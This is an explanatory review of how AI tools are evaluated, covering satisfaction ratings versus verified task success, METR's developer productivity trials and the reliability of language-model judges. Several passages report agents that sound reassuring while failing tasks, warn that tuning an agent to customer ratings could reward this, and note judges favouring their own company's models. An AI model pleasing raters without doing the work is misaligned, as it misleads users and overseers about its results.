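Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, requested raw data from 386 usability studies and received 73 usable datasets. They sorted the measures into the three ISO components of usability and averaged the correlations across studies. Effectiveness (such as making few errors) correlated with efficiency (such as speed) at 0.25, efficiency with satisfaction at 0.20, and effectiveness with satisfaction at 0.16. Satisfaction and effectiveness therefore shared less than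 3% of their variance (the square of their correlation).

Measurement error may explain part of this, because it lowers correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures had a reliability of only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.33 would appear as about 0.16. Even 0.33 is modest, so a satisfaction score is a poor substitute for checking whether people got things right.

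The ratings were still somewhat related to performance. Satisfaction and effectiveness were positively correlated in 86% of the studies, and error rates were about 13% for the interfaces people preferred and 18% for the others. Hornbæk and Law also cite an earlier review by Nielsen and Levy in which, about three-quarters of the time, users preferred the system they performed best with.

A few studies asked participants how well they had performed. Their answers correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.22 (six studies) and actual speed at 0.30 (five studies). Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so Hornbæk and Law call both negligible, but five or six studies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Both figures are also higher than the 0.16 correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness.

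Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found stronger relationships in data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers, websites and accounting software. The strength depended on when people gave their ratings. These correlations all use each user's averages:

| Performance measure | Correlation with ratings after each task | Correlation with one rating at the end |
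|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Time taken | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Errors | −0.45 | −0.16 |

A rating given at the end of a session covers all the tasks together, so it probably reflects each one less accurately. A lone rater therefore has good reason to score each answer immediately instead of giving a tool one mark after several prompts.

However, nearly all of these tests covered only one product each. They show that people who struggled with a product tended to be less satisfied with it. That doesn't guarantee that the better of two products will get the higher rating.

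### Satisfied customers whose tasks had failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared ratings with task success for AI agents that handle customer service for a shop and an airline. Other language models played the customers, with personalities that ranged from cooperative to impatient. The main experiment covered 25 agents from six companies and about 3,700 conversations.

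The team measured success with what it calls a verifiable reward. Each task has a known correct result, and a program mainly checks whether the agent took the required actions and left the company's database in the right state. The reward is 1 if the conversation passes and 0 if it fails, so a polite agent that promises a refund but never issues it gets 0.

Three people then rated 150 conversations from 1 to 7, without knowing the outcomes or one another's scores. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. The panel was satisfied with 40 conversations (a score of 5 or more), but the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%).

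That figure needs to be compared with the failure rate for the whole sample, which was 57.3% (86 of 150 conversations). The other 110 conversations contained 63 failures, also 57.3%, so the agent failed about as often when the panel was satisfied as when it was not. Across all 150 conversations, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.01. The panel's ratings were therefore not a valid measure of success, even though they were reliable.

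The team stratified the sample, drawing conversations from chosen groups instead of at random. It included 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the team had deliberately weakened by limiting how much they could write, how many steps they could take or how many errors they could make. This helps explain why the failure rate was higher than the 40.2% in the main experiment. The 57.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often the AI fails satisfied customers in general.

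One crippled version could take only six steps. To change an order, an agent has to confirm the customer's identity, find the order, make the change and confirm it. This version ran out of steps partway through and never completed a task, but the panel gave it an average of 4.6 out of 7. The standard version completed 67% of its tasks and averaged 4.2. Each version had only about a dozen rated conversations, so the difference may be due to chance, but the panel clearly didn't penalise the crippled version for failing every time.

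The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, but none of these ratings had a correlation with task success above 0.09. Helpfulness is probably the closest to intent match, but 63% of the conversations that scored well on it had failed. The five ratings were closely related to one another, so they may mostly reflect one overall impression.

### What the raters could see

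The panel's raters didn't know what had happened in the database, so their ratings don't show that people are bad at judging success. Two kinds of LLM judge (a large language model that scores conversations) show how much this information matters. One imitated a shopper and saw only the conversation, while the other imitated a supervisor and also saw the task and the agent's actions.

| Rater | Failures among conversations it rated satisfying | Failures among all conversations |
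|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| LLM judge as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| LLM judge as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor halved the failure rate, but one in five of the conversations it approved had still failed. It also had instructions to prioritize solving the task and following company policy, so the extra evidence may not be the only reason it did better.

Someone testing a research assistant is often in the shopper's position. A wrong answer can read well and cite plausible papers, and the rater won't know it is wrong without opening them. Checking the sources before scoring gives the rater some of the evidence the supervisor had.

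Bodhwani and colleagues also report a test on mathematics tutoring. People rated 31 of the conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. The paper doesn't give the failure rate for the other conversations, so we can't tell from this result whether highly rated conversations were less likely to end with a wrong answer.

### Ranking agents by their average scores

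A rating that is a poor measure of one conversation may still be useful when averaged over many. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the supervisor, ranking the 25 agents by average score produced almost the same order as ranking them by success rate, with a correlation of 0.94. With three other language models as the supervisor, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.94.

Even the shopper's satisfaction ratings ranked the agents fairly well. The averages Bodhwani and colleagues publish for each agent have a correlation of about 0.84 with success. This can be consistent with their claim that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success, because the claim rests mainly on individual conversations. An average over roughly 150 conversations can reveal a difference between agents that is invisible in any one of them.

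How closely ratings track success depends on how the agents fail, though. Among the 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shopper's averages correlated only 0.35 with success. A weak model is probably clumsy in conversation as well as worse at the task, which lowers its satisfaction scores, whereas a good model that stops halfway still writes pleasantly.

Rankings were also much less reliable for agents of similar quality. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the supervisor preferred the worse one in about 1% of pairs. When they differed by less, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs (27 of 87). The 95% confidence interval for that 31% is 12% to 50%. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the interval only just rules out the supervisor being worse than guessing on these pairs.

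Some of these errors may come from the success rates. Each has a standard error of about 3 to 6 points, so an agent that scored slightly lower could be the better one. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose when two scores were very close cut the error rate to about 15% for the remaining pairs.

LLM judges may also favour their own company's models. Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents 0.75 points higher, relative to other agents, than GPT-5.5 did on the seven-point scale. This barely affected the overall ranking, but it could change the result when two agents have close scores or when an agent must reach a minimum score.

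### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge their own performance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers predicted how long each task would take, and the researchers then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI.

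Developers expected AI to reduce their task time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so anyone relying only on the developers' estimates would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The main measure was the time that developers themselves reported for each task, so the study doesn't establish that timing work is more reliable than asking for opinions. The team checked some of these reports against screen recordings. Its detailed analysis of how developers spent their time excluded any recording whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%.

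The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and their predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the times they later reported. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. They had no direct experience of that, because they did each task only once. The trial could estimate it because random assignment created two comparable groups of tasks.

A single rater who says that a tool "saves time" is making the same kind of guess. To test it, the rater could list twenty tasks, toss a coin to decide whether to use the tool for each one, and record how long each takes, though this would measure only that rater's speed.

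### What METR's follow-up changed

The developers in the first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) gives these estimates of how AI changed the time that tasks took:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
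| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The follow-up suggests a speed-up, although both of its intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks makes the study underestimate how much AI helps.

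An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Its assumptions were chosen to favour AI, so the estimate shows how much selection could matter but isn't a best guess.

Time had also become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so it was unclear which minutes belonged to which task. METR now calls its main estimate a bad proxy for AI's real effect on these developers' productivity.

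The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the follow-up doesn't overturn the finding that people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves.

### Comparing the proxies

Recording a proxy measure is often more repeatable than giving a rating, but the result may still change with new users, new tasks or another run of the tool.

| Proxy | How repeatable it is | What can bias it | What it misses |
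|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate count | Very, for a saved list | Rules for matching versions of a paper | Whether the sources are relevant |
| Overlap between runs | Exact for two saved lists, but a third run may differ | List length and updates between runs | Whether the repeated sources are any good |
| Task completion | High for a saved result if a program checks it | Choice of tasks and definition of success | Effort, annoyance and whether it was the right task |
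| Time | High with a clear start and end, but people vary widely | Practice, multitasking and failed attempts | Quality and value of the work |
| Acceptance or edit rate | High for saved logs | Users' standards and the size of each suggestion | Errors that users don't notice |
| Usage logs | High for saved logs | Price, habit and employers' rules | Why people use the tool |

Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold reduced You.com's list from 82 sources to 23 by removing duplicates. Two people doing this can get different totals if only one of them counts a preprint and the published article as the same source. Kong and Cao point out that repetition on a website can be clutter in one situation and a useful backup in another. Likewise, a second link to the same paper is a nuisance when counting sources but helps a reader who can't get past the first link's paywall.

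Overlap between runs measures a tool's consistency, not the quality of its results. A tool that returns the same 50 irrelevant papers twice scores 100%. A tool that picks 50 papers at random from 200 relevant ones would score about 14%, because two of its lists would share about 12.5 papers on average, out of 87.5 different papers in total. That is lower than three of the four overlaps in the benchmark, even though every paper is relevant. Overlap matters most to people who need to repeat a search exactly, such as those doing a systematic review.

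Task completion is the closest of these proxies to intent match, but a crude version can miss most failures. Bodhwani and colleagues tested a measure that records only whether a conversation reached its normal end. It detected their crippled agents better than the paid LLM judge did, with a correlation with success of 0.87 compared to the judge's 0.80. But in the main experiment, 96.5% of failed conversations also ended normally, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Similarly, a document tool can answer every prompt without an error message and still get the answers wrong.

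Even a perfect check can give an imprecise success rate if there are too few tasks. A tool that succeeds on 12 of 20 tasks has a success rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 164 tasks, about the size of the full set Bodhwani and colleagues used, the margin is about 7.5 points. A lone rater who marks 20 prompts pass or fail instead of scoring them removes much of the subjectivity but still can't tell two similar tools apart.

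People can save time without producing proportionally more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI affected their work. The median worker reported a threefold increase in speed, but the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one. These figures are the workers' own estimates, and people who choose to answer such a survey may not be typical.

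Acceptance rates are subjective even though software records them, because each acceptance is a user's yes-or-no judgment. A strict user rejects suggestions that a lenient one keeps. In METR's first trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in the Cursor code editor, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. An acceptance rate counts code that needs an hour of repairs the same as code that needs none. Edit rates capture some of that work, but people also edit good text to suit their taste and leave errors they don't notice.

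Usage logs can cover far more people than an experiment, but those people have chosen the tool or had it chosen for them. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down on average. They may have found it less tiring or believed that it saved time. Longer use isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a conversation can be long when the tool is absorbing or when it keeps getting the request wrong. For the 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents' cost and conversation length correlated only weakly with success, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

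Counts of output have a similar problem. Becker and colleagues note that AI can add lines of code without adding any function, and that developers can split the same work into more pieces. They defined the tasks before assigning them so that neither would count as extra output.

### Choices hidden inside a proxy

Someone has to decide what counts as success, even if a program then applies the check the same way every time. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy, time and error rates depend on clear criteria and consistent behaviour, and many uses of generative AI have neither. If a student asks for a few good papers, the check could require five relevant sources, or no invented ones, or at least one review article, and each rule could favour a different tool.

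Task success also depends on who uses the tool, even when nobody rates it. When Bodhwani and colleagues changed the language model that played the customer in a set of shop conversations, but kept the tasks and agents the same, the success rate fell from 32% to 21%. In another comparison, it fell from 47% with the default customer to 27% with a mixture of personalities. A lone tester who writes clear prompts and patiently corrects mistakes could make a tool look more successful than it would be for most people.

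Checks may also include a judgment that isn't obvious from the final number. For some of the shop tasks, after the database check had passed, a language model judged whether the agent's answer met a written requirement. The airline tasks didn't need this step.

The method of analysis can also change the result. In METR's first trial, average times were 34% longer with AI. Chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for how long developers had expected each task to take, and the estimate fell to 19%. The adjustment makes sense, but it shows that a percentage based on time can depend on the analysts' choices.

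It helps to write these decisions down before the test, as with rating criteria. Someone else can then apply a different rule to the same outputs, which is easier than asking the original rater what they meant by a score of 3.

### When developers aim for the proxy

A proxy can stop being useful once people try to improve their score on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A company that promises to raise the overlap between repeated searches could store the first list for each question and show it again, which would give a perfect score without finding any better papers. It could also reduce duplicates by showing fewer sources, or raise its acceptance rate by offering only short, safe suggestions.

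If a company adjusts an agent until customers rate its conversations highly, it may teach the agent to sound reassuring instead of solving the customer's problem. Bodhwani and colleagues give this as a reason never to choose agents by satisfaction alone. They didn't train an agent to please its raters, so their results show that an agent can sound reassuring without solving the problem, but not how much such training would make this worse.

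A verifiable check makes it harder for an agent to score well without doing the work, but only the work that the check covers. An agent could learn to make the right database change and ignore whether the customer understood it. Keeping some tasks secret, replacing them regularly and reporting at least one measure that the developers aren't trying to improve all make this less likely.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using measures that need few resources for routine changes and repeating the full check when the judge or the simulated customers change, or when the candidates are close. Someone comparing research tools could similarly count duplicates for every answer and carefully read the sources for a random sample of answers.

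### What ratings capture that checks miss

The choice between ratings and objective measures depends on what someone wants to know. Satisfaction is part of the ISO definition of usability, and asking users is the most direct way to measure it. Ratings are therefore better evidence of whether people enjoyed using a tool than task time, which is only a proxy for enjoyment.

Someone can complete a task and still have a bad experience. An airline customer who gets a refund after explaining the problem six times counts as a success in the database. A low rating records that something went wrong, and a written reason can help the company fix it. Some developers in METR's study said that working with AI took less effort. If they valued that more than speed, a high rating for Cursor was reasonable even though their estimate of the time saved was wrong.

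A tool can also complete the wrong task. A search assistant might correctly list ten papers on emotional contagion when the user needed papers on emotional synchrony. If the person who wrote the success check also misunderstood the need, a check for ten real, relevant papers would pass that list. The user would notice the mistake at once, as MyScholarQA's users noticed faults that its automatic measures had missed.

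Researchers can also make ratings more dependable by using an established questionnaire. Hornbæk and Law compared established satisfaction questionnaires with ones made up for a single study. The established ones had an average reliability (how consistently people answer related questions) of 0.81, and none was below 0.73. The home-made ones averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.92, so some were almost useless. Even a consistent questionnaire doesn't show that another person would give similar answers.

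Having both measures is most informative when they disagree. If a tool passes the check but gets a low rating, the rater can look for a frustrating interface or a need that the check left out. If it fails the check but gets a high rating, the rater may have overlooked an error, or the check may be wrong. To decide which, the rater usually has to reread the saved output, which doesn't require a second rater.

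## Studies that use a language model as the second rater

A lone evaluator who has saved the tool's outputs can have a large language model score them too. The model is usually the cheapest second rater available, and it can score hundreds of answers in the time a person needs for a few. How much it adds depends on what information it is given and on whether its mistakes differ from the evaluator's.

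### Setting up a judge

The evaluator gives the model a rubric, the material to judge and a fixed format for its reply. To score a document tool for intent match, the model needs the prompt, a description of the user's need, the tool's answer, and either the uploaded paper or a reference answer. Without either the paper or a reference answer, it can only judge whether the tool's answer sounds right.

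*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that operate a phone for a simulated user, whose requests leave out details such as the time of a restaurant booking. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, receives an unusually large amount of evidence: every screenshot and action, the user's profile and the details the user had in mind. It marks each criterion separately as a pass or fail, and gives a pass only if there is clear evidence for it.

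A judge can also compare two outputs. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had two models read pairs of conversations and choose the one in each pair that the user would find more satisfying, or declare a tie. The team randomised the order of each pair in case a judge favoured whichever conversation came first, and told the judges not to favour shorter conversations.

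The choice of model also affects the scores. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three models to judge the same replies from 26 chatbots against nine rules, such as not flattering the user and not inventing a personal life. On the rule against prolonging conversations unnecessarily, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79% of replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49%. Claude Opus 4.6 also seemed to favour Claude Opus models by about 4 percentage points compared with GPT-5.4. It's therefore safer to choose a judge from a company whose tools aren't in the comparison.

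All three judges still ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96. As with human raters, differences in severity mostly cancel out when the same judge scores everything. But the chatbots' violation rates ranged from 14% to 67%, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a judge can separate two similar tools.

### Why a repeatable judge isn't an independent one

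As in Kishore's example, a judge can give almost identical scores when it rates the same output again. But if it misreads the rubric, it will probably do so for every output, and averaging repeated runs won't correct the error.

Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make mistakes on the same items when choosing the better of two answers. They summarise the overlap with this formula:

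effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The error correlation is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items. Hossain and his co-authors made ten judges by giving five small models two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 judges with unrelated mistakes would.

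Stronger models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the formula, the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. They were still far more accurate than the ten small judges, so a weaker model isn't a better choice just because its errors are different.

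Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they matched the majority 91% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges with the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Changing the prompt or the randomness setting made little difference.

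Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels. If a label is wrong or an item is ambiguous, several good judges will disagree with the label in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. It lists possible reasons, including overly literal readings of the rubric, conventions that the rubric didn't mention, and disagreement among the human raters. Its data can't distinguish between them.

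### Where models agree with people

Four studies from 2026, including those by Huang and colleagues and by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, measured agreement among people as well as between people and models. In the third, *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), two researchers and two models, ChatGPT and Claude, rated 280 papers for relevance to a review of how food systems change. In the fourth, *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026), four people and the small model Gemma 3 27B scored AI-made phone stands and beams for how well they resembled branching trees.

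| Study | What the raters judged | Items | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Inventing a personal life | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Huang and colleagues | All nine rules | 180 | 0.73 | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Huang and colleagues | Flattery | 20 | 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | More satisfying conversation | 175 pairs | 0.19 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
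| Lahlou and colleagues | Relevance of papers | 280 | 0.31 | −0.01 and 0.17 |
| Stewart and colleagues | Phone stands | 50 | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Stewart and colleagues | Beams | 50 | 0.22 to 0.32 | −0.11 to 0.02 |

The studies used different scales and models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the models did best on a question with an explicit, checkable answer, which was whether a chatbot had invented a personal life. If a chatbot describes its childhood home, for example, a judge can cite that sentence as evidence.

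Flattery is harder to judge because the rater has to decide how much praise a message deserves. The two people who rated each reply agreed 90% of the time, but each model agreed with them only 65% to 70% of the time. The models agreed much better with one another (kappas of 0.68 to 0.82) over a much larger set of replies. An evaluator who checked one model's flattery scores against another's would probably have wrongly concluded that the scores were reliable. The human comparison used only 20 replies, though, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

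Language models can also agree with each other more than people do when the rating is a matter of taste. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (Falk, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two people rated the novelty of 30 software projects. Their kappa was 0.18 when the team divided the scores into low and high, while two of the four small models reached 0.59 with each other.

Similar average scores can also hide poor agreement. Stewart's team found that the model and the four people gave the beams almost identical averages, 3.00 and 2.97, although kappa was close to zero. The model gave mostly middling scores, whereas people were more willing to give a 1 or a 5. The team suggests that the model could serve as a fifth rater for the phone stands, but its highest kappa with any person there was 0.16, below the lowest between two people, 0.24. A newer model might do better.

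For literature relevance, the researchers and Claude each had a list of 31 top papers, and only six papers were on both. Two random lists of 31 from 280 papers would share about 3.4 (31 × 31 / 280), so six isn't much better than chance. Lahlou and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the models' preference for mainstream work. That's plausible, but another possible reason is that the researchers knew what their project needed and had discussed their choices with each other. Their kappa before the discussion was only 0.31, so another pair of researchers might have chosen a rather different list.

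A judge is at a greater disadvantage when only the user knows what they want. Models couldn't reliably predict what MyScholarQA's users would dislike, and Gemini's judgments reflected users' opinions of an AI health coach less well than professional coaches' judgments did. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues didn't test this, because the users in their conversations were simulated, so the human annotators and the models were both guessing what someone else would have liked.

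### The ceiling on agreement with one person

In that study, people agreed with the models more than with each other. A single person's ratings contain so much error that this can happen even if the models are mediocre judges, so it doesn't show that the models were better than people.

In Müller and colleagues' study, single ratings of satisfaction had a reliability of 0.30, which limited their correlation with other measures to about 0.55. To see where that limit comes from, suppose one person's scores have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.30 reflects quality and 0.70 is error. A perfect judge's scores would follow quality exactly, so their variance would be 0.30, and all of it would be shared with the person's scores. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together:

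highest correlation = 0.30 / √(0.30 × 1.0) = √0.30 ≈ 0.55

Scores from two people with this reliability would correlate at only 0.30, because both sets contain error. A language-model judge whose scores correlate at 0.35 with one person's therefore agrees with that person more closely than a second person would. But the judge's correlation with quality is 0.35 / 0.55, or 0.64, so its scores leave more than half of the variance in quality unexplained.

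Averaging several people's scores raises the ceiling. The last column shows a good judge, whose correlation with quality is 0.80:

| People averaged | Reliability | Correlation with a perfect judge | Correlation with a good judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

With one person's ratings, the correlations for the perfect judge and the good one differ by 0.11, which is hard to detect in a small check. On 30 outputs, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.76. If the correlation is low, the evaluator can't tell whether the judge's ratings or the person's are inaccurate.

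The ceiling assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the person's. If both prefer long answers, their scores can correlate at more than 0.55 without either being accurate. Rewriting the judge's instructions until it agrees with one person can also raise the correlation without improving accuracy, because the judge may copy that person's preferences. Testing the final instructions on new outputs shows whether the judge can predict that person's scores, but only ratings from other people can show whether those scores are typical.

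### Two papers with one human rating per item

Ning and colleagues checked their language-model judge on 100 runs by AI agents. Two annotators each rated a different 50 runs, so each item had only one human rating. The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and, in 97% of runs, on whether the whole task had succeeded (kappa 0.94).

These figures are more informative than a low figure would have been, because they imply a minimum reliability for the human labels. When two raters pass a similar share of items, kappa is close to an ordinary correlation, so the ceiling formula can be used in reverse. A correlation of 0.89 requires human labels with a reliability of at least 0.89², or 0.79, as long as the judge and the annotators didn't make the same mistakes. Such high reliability is believable because the criteria are things like whether the agent booked the right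 restaurant for the right number of people.

The check can't show how often the two annotators would have agreed with each other, or whether one was stricter. Reporting the judge's agreement with each annotator separately would have given some indication. The check also doesn't show that a judge can work out what somebody wants, because the team told the judge what the simulated user wanted. For the same reason, the scores can't show whether a real user would have been satisfied. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed with the first on 95.9% of criteria, but the two models could make the same errors.

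*CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang, 2026) presents a system that writes multiple-choice questions about programming. A second model, the validator, checks each question on seven points, such as whether the marked answer is correct. Six experienced teachers each reviewed a different set of questions, 288 in total. They agreed with the validator between 82.5% and 98.4% of the time, depending on the point.

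Part of that agreement may come from the review form. The teachers saw the validator's verdict and explanation beside each question and clicked "Agree" or "Disagree". They had to write a reason when they disagreed, so agreeing was less work. Agreement might have been lower if they had judged each question before seeing the verdict and explanation.

High agreement also doesn't show that the validator could spot bad questions. For clear wording, the published percentages imply that the validator approved all 288 questions and the teachers rejected six. A program that approved every question without reading it would have had the same agreement, about 98%, and kappa is exactly zero. The agreement figure mainly shows that the teachers found the questions clear.

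The validator caught eight of the 12 questions that the teachers judged to have the wrong answer marked as correct. It did much worse at checking whether the wrong options were plausible enough to reveal students' misunderstandings. It approved 45 questions that the teachers rejected on this point and caught at most 13 others, so it missed at least three-quarters of the questions they rejected for this reason.

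Duan and colleagues rightly say that they can't calculate agreement between the teachers, because the teachers rated different questions. They conclude that the teachers applied comparable standards because they agreed with the validator at similar rates. But two teachers could each reject 5% of the questions for different reasons. Having all six review the same 20 questions would have tested directly whether their standards were comparable.

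### Correcting many model scores with a few human ones

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a few human scores and many model scores. With a method called prediction-powered inference, the evaluator scores a random sample of outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and many more. The sample shows how far the judge is off on average, and the evaluator uses that difference to correct the rest:

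corrected average = judge's average on the other outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a person scores 40 of a tool's answers, with an average of 3.4. A language model scores the same 40 answers, with an average of 3.8, and 400 others, with an average of 3.9. The model's average on the shared answers is 0.4 points higher than the person's, so the corrected average for the other 400 is 3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5.

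The gain is in precision. The standard error of the corrected average is:

√(variance of judge's scores / 400 + variance of the differences / 40)

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the differences between human and judge have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the combined estimate is √(1.0/400 + 0.49/40), or 0.12 points. If the person's scores also have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 40 human scores alone would have a standard error of 0.16. The person would need to give about 68 scores to match the combined estimate's precision without the judge.

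With a poor judge, the correction can make the estimate less precise. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error would be 0.18, which is larger than it would be without the judge. Refined versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.

Unreliable human scores also limit the gain. If the person's reliability is 0.30, the differences between their scores and even a perfect judge's have a variance of 0.70, and the 40 human scores combined with the judge give only as much precision as about 55 human scores alone. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

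The sample that the person scores has to be random. If it includes only answers that look suspicious, the correction will reflect only the judge's errors on those answers. Each tool also needs its own sample, because the judge may score one tool too high and another too low. Applying the same correction to every tool would leave their ranking unchanged.

### When the human scores come from one biased person

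Prediction-powered inference estimates the average score the human rater would have given if they had scored everything. If that rater is biased, the corrected average has the same bias. Suppose most people would give the tool in the example an average of 4.0, but this rater scores it half a point lower. The judge's average of 3.9 was nearly right, and the correction moves it to 3.5. The 95% confidence interval, about 3.3 to 3.7, excludes 4.0, and more scores from the judge would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

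If the rater is equally strict with every tool, her strictness cancels out when the tools are compared, but a preference for one tool doesn't. If she gives ChatPDF an extra 0.3 points because she likes its style, the correction adds about 0.3 points to its average score, which covers hundreds of answers she has never read.

The best remedy is again to divide the prompts among several people and have each person score every tool on their share. With four people scoring ten of the 40 prompts each, the illustrative variances used earlier imply that the typical error from severity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 points, and the error from personal liking from 0.3 to 0.15.
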